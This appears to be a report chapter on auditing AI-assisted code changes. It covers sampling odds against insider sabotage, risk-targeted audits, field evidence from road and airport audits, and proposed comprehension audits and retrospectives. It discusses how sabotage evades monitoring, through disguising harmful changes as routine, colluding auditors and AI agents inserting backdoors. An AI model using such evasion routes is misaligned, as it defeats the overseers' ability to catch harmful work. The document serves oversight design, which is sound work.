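Suppose auditors check a random fraction q of changes, and an insider submits k harmful ones. The chance that the auditors check at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If auditors check a random 5% of changes, an insider who sabotages 20 changes has a 64% chance of having at least one audited, while an insider who needs only one disastrous change has a 5% chance. If auditors overlook half of all well-hidden sabotage, the chances of catching these insiders fall to 40% and 2.5%. These chances depend on the share of changes audited, so audit hours have to grow with output to keep the same protection.

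Even a low chance of being caught can deter someone with a lot to lose. If that chance is 5%, a single bad change is a losing bet when the penalty for being caught is more than 19 times the gain from success. An engineer who could lose their job for skipping a tedious security check would probably not take that risk, but a spy who plans to leave the country might. An AI agent has no career to protect, so the threat of an audit may have no effect on it, although repeated audits can still expose a model that often misbehaves.

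An audit after the merge may also come too late. To have a 95% chance of stopping one catastrophic change, the team would have to check at least 95% of changes before they took effect, even if its auditors missed nothing.

### Aiming the sample at risky changes

The team can improve these odds if it can tell which changes are more likely to be harmful. Suppose a classifier marks 320 of the 3,200 changes as risky, and 80% of harmful changes fall in that group. If the team spends 120 of its 160 audits there and 40 on the rest, the chance of checking a given harmful change rises from 5% to 30%. Alternatively, it could give every risky change a 12-minute review, which takes 64 hours, and spend the other 16 hours on random checks of routine changes. The team would then review about 81% of harmful changes, though less closely than in a 30-minute audit.

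All of this depends on how well the classifier sorts changes by risk. An insider who can make a harmful change look routine faces a 1.4% chance of an audit under the first plan, compared with 5% under plain random sampling. The team therefore needs to keep auditing some low-risk changes at random, to make disguise less safe for an insider and to check for classifier errors. It also has to weight the results when it estimates its overall fault rate, because under the first plan each fault found among routine changes stands for 72 changes, and each one found among risky changes stands for fewer than three.

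### Village roads in Indonesia

Most field experiments on audits concern public money. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with government funds. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen subdistricts, officials learned before building began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

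To measure theft, engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% of the money was still missing. Even so, the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concludes that the reduction was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

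The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, that did not prove theft. An audit of code approvals could likewise find mostly procedural breaches if it checked only that every change had an approver's name on it. Punishment also mattered, as audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years.

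Some officials may also have turned to favours that the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption replaced another, although relatives might have been more reliable workers.

The experiment tested an audit that was certain to happen, so it is only indirect evidence for sampling. About 28% of the money went missing in the villages left with a 4% audit risk, which is close to the example team's 5%. An experiment in Brazil is closer to sampling. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, estimate that raising local governments' annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points cut the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption by about ten points. They found no effect on the quality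 of health services or on whether cash benefits went to eligible people.

Audits can also weaken other checks. In some villages, Olken had encouraged residents to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money, with little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020), found that this encouragement had worked well in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. Approvers might likewise read less carefully if they expect auditors to catch what they miss.

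These results give companies a reason to announce audits in advance and attach consequences to them. They are weaker evidence that audits reduce honest mistakes, because the prospect of an audit prevents only the mistakes people could have avoided by taking more care.

### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Auditors who miss faults will underestimate the fault rate, and the team cannot correct the estimate without knowing how many faults the auditors miss. Airports measure how often their screeners miss threats by using software to add a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to a small share of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, learns at once whether the item was planted and, if it was, looks at the bag again without it.

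*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million showings of planted images to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who found more planted items also did better in covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items in their baggage. However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted ones. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may have come to recognise pictures that the airport used repeatedly.

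A useful score also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted items per screener to roughly separate better performers from worse ones, and between 159 and 324 to reach the reliability they recommend when a score has consequences for the individual. If the example team planted faults in 3% of its original 400 weekly changes, each of its four approvers would see about three a week. Collecting 100 results would take eight months for one approver, but only about eight weeks for all four together. The team could therefore learn its overall miss rate long before it could fairly rank its approvers.

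Planted items may help to sustain attention as well as measure it, because they make faults less rare, but the evidence is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms. In another of Wolfe's studies, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport screeners found more weapons during such a burst and continued to do better after it ended. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. That comparison was with two readers, so test cases could still help a single reader.

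Planting faults is harder in code than in X-rays. The company must remove every planted fault before the change takes effect, even if the approver misses it, or the fault will end up in its own product. Planted faults must also resemble the ones agents make. If approvers learn to recognize planted faults by their style, their scores will rise while they continue to miss real ones.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test closer to the airports' covert ones. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors in a sealed copy of its working environment, then record the share of attempts that its oversight caught. This would measure whether reviewers and monitoring tools can stop sabotage, but not how often a model would attempt it unprompted.

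### An oral examination for AI-assisted work

A reviewer can find no fault in a change that nobody on the team understands. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which examine the people responsible for a piece of work instead of the work itself. An audit would run as follows:

1. Independent auditors learn the company's systems and follow its work as it develops.
2. They pick a contribution, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, which may consist of hundreds of changes. Some picks are random, while others follow warning signs such as a fall in review comments.
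3. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers.
5. The auditors grade the group's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
6. A failure halts development of the contribution and any release that depends on it until the team has closed the gap. The team can appeal to a review board, but the halt stays in force meanwhile.

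The group passes if, for each important aspect of the work, at least one member can answer adequately. That member must have understood it when the team accepted the work, so learning it the night before does not count. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole industry lacks that knowledge.

The paper illustrates the method with an invented case. A team has built a system that tests versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Its leader describes the design well and tells the auditors that the system excludes any test run that stops early. When they ask to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the system instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore have won, and nobody present knows whether one has. The team fails the audit, even though a person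 had reviewed every pull request.

In a second invented case, an engineer ran a test twice, discarded the odd result without good justification and forgot to file a report. The team still passes the audit because the engineer understands the analysis and can discuss its flaws. A pass therefore doesn't guarantee that the work is correct. The audit might also miss an insider who understands a backdoor and explains everything except that.

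### Cost, gaming and secrecy

No company has yet reported trying a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving auditors access. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, enough time for an approver to review about 227 changes at 12 minutes each. Auditing a contribution of that many changes would therefore take as long as ordinary review. Audits save time by leaving most contributions unchecked, so they can miss rare failures. If one contribution in 100 is dangerously misunderstood, 22 random audits have a 20% chance of including one.

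It would also be hard to tell from the pilot whether the method works. If every team passed, either the staff understood their work or the auditors asked poor questions, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the pilot could not show which. The airports' method would help. The company could ask a few groups to present work they had no part in, without telling the auditors, and count how many passed.

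Teams have a reason to game an audit that can halt a release. Short notice and unplanned follow-up questions make cramming harder, and the proposal forbids punishing individuals for a failure so that they have less reason to bluff. But their colleagues will still know whose answers delayed the launch. A team can also satisfy the rules without cheating by having one person learn everything, but it then loses that knowledge if the person leaves. Asking a second member some of the same questions would reveal this.

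Auditors need access to source code, training methods and unreleased results, so every new auditor is another person who could leak them. The proposal recommends rotating auditors to bring in new perspectives, but rotation also increases the number of people with that access. The company would keep the full reports confidential and might publish redacted versions, so outsiders would have to trust the auditors' grades without seeing most of the evidence.

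### Who chooses and pays the auditor

How far an audit can be trusted depends partly on who hired the auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

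In a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, researchers changed how half of them were audited. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and an independent agency repeated a random sample of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment does not show which one mattered most. It also dealt with measurements that a second team could repeat, but nobody can rerun an oral examination on people who have already heard the questions.

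AI companies are a long way from this arrangement. There are few leading developers, few organisations have the expertise to audit them, and companies mostly grant access voluntarily. An auditor who fails a company's most important project may not be invited back. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, and although Anthropic removed nothing, that right shows how much control a company can have over an outside check. Bodkin and colleagues regard mandatory audits by someone the company did not choose as a strong safeguard, and a central fund like Gujarat's would strengthen it.

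### Looking back at what review missed

Chan and colleagues propose judging oversight by its results, through "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". A company would randomly sample AI-generated pull requests, data analyses and records of how someone monitored a training run. For each item, it would note whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, before the work was used, or afterwards. The company could then calculate, for each level of review, what share of the work was defective and how long the defects took to find.

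These figures could show whether more review goes with fewer faults, which approval records can't. But a simple comparison would mislead, because companies give their riskiest work the most review. If 6% of changes with two reviewers have faults, compared with 2% of unreviewed changes, the reviewers may still have caught many other faults. Changes that nobody examined will also seem to have fewer faults than they do. To avoid both problems, the company would have to randomly vary the level of review among similar changes, then check all the sampled work equally closely.

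Chan and colleagues rate the method's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because experts disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. They also expect companies to treat the results as sensitive, since they could expose weak oversight. Bodkin and colleagues object that retrospectives reveal trouble only after it has happened and set no level at which work must stop. Their own proposal has a clear stopping rule, but it rests on the untested assumption that teams able to explain their work let fewer serious faults through. A company could test this by using both methods on the same contributions and comparing the grades with the faults found later.

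### Whether auditors become the new approvers

When four approvers must consent to every change, each can block whatever reaches them. Sampling shifts most of that power away from them, much of it to authors, whose work takes effect without a colleague's consent, and some to auditors. A scheme the size of the proposed pilot would have two auditors, with wide discretion over what to examine. If their grades were binding, either could delay a major release.

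A corrupt auditor is still less dangerous than a corrupt approver if the sample is random. Suppose two auditors each check half the sample, and one secretly works with the insider who submits 20 harmful changes. The chance of catching the insider falls from 64% to 40%, or to zero if the corrupt auditor also chooses which changes to sample.

A company can limit this power by dividing it. A program can draw the sample so that nobody knows it in advance, a second auditor can repeat some of the checks, and people outside both the audit team and the project can hear appeals. Like the policy file in Anthropic's approval system, the sampling program gives power to whoever can edit it, so changes to it should need two approvals even if most other code needs none.
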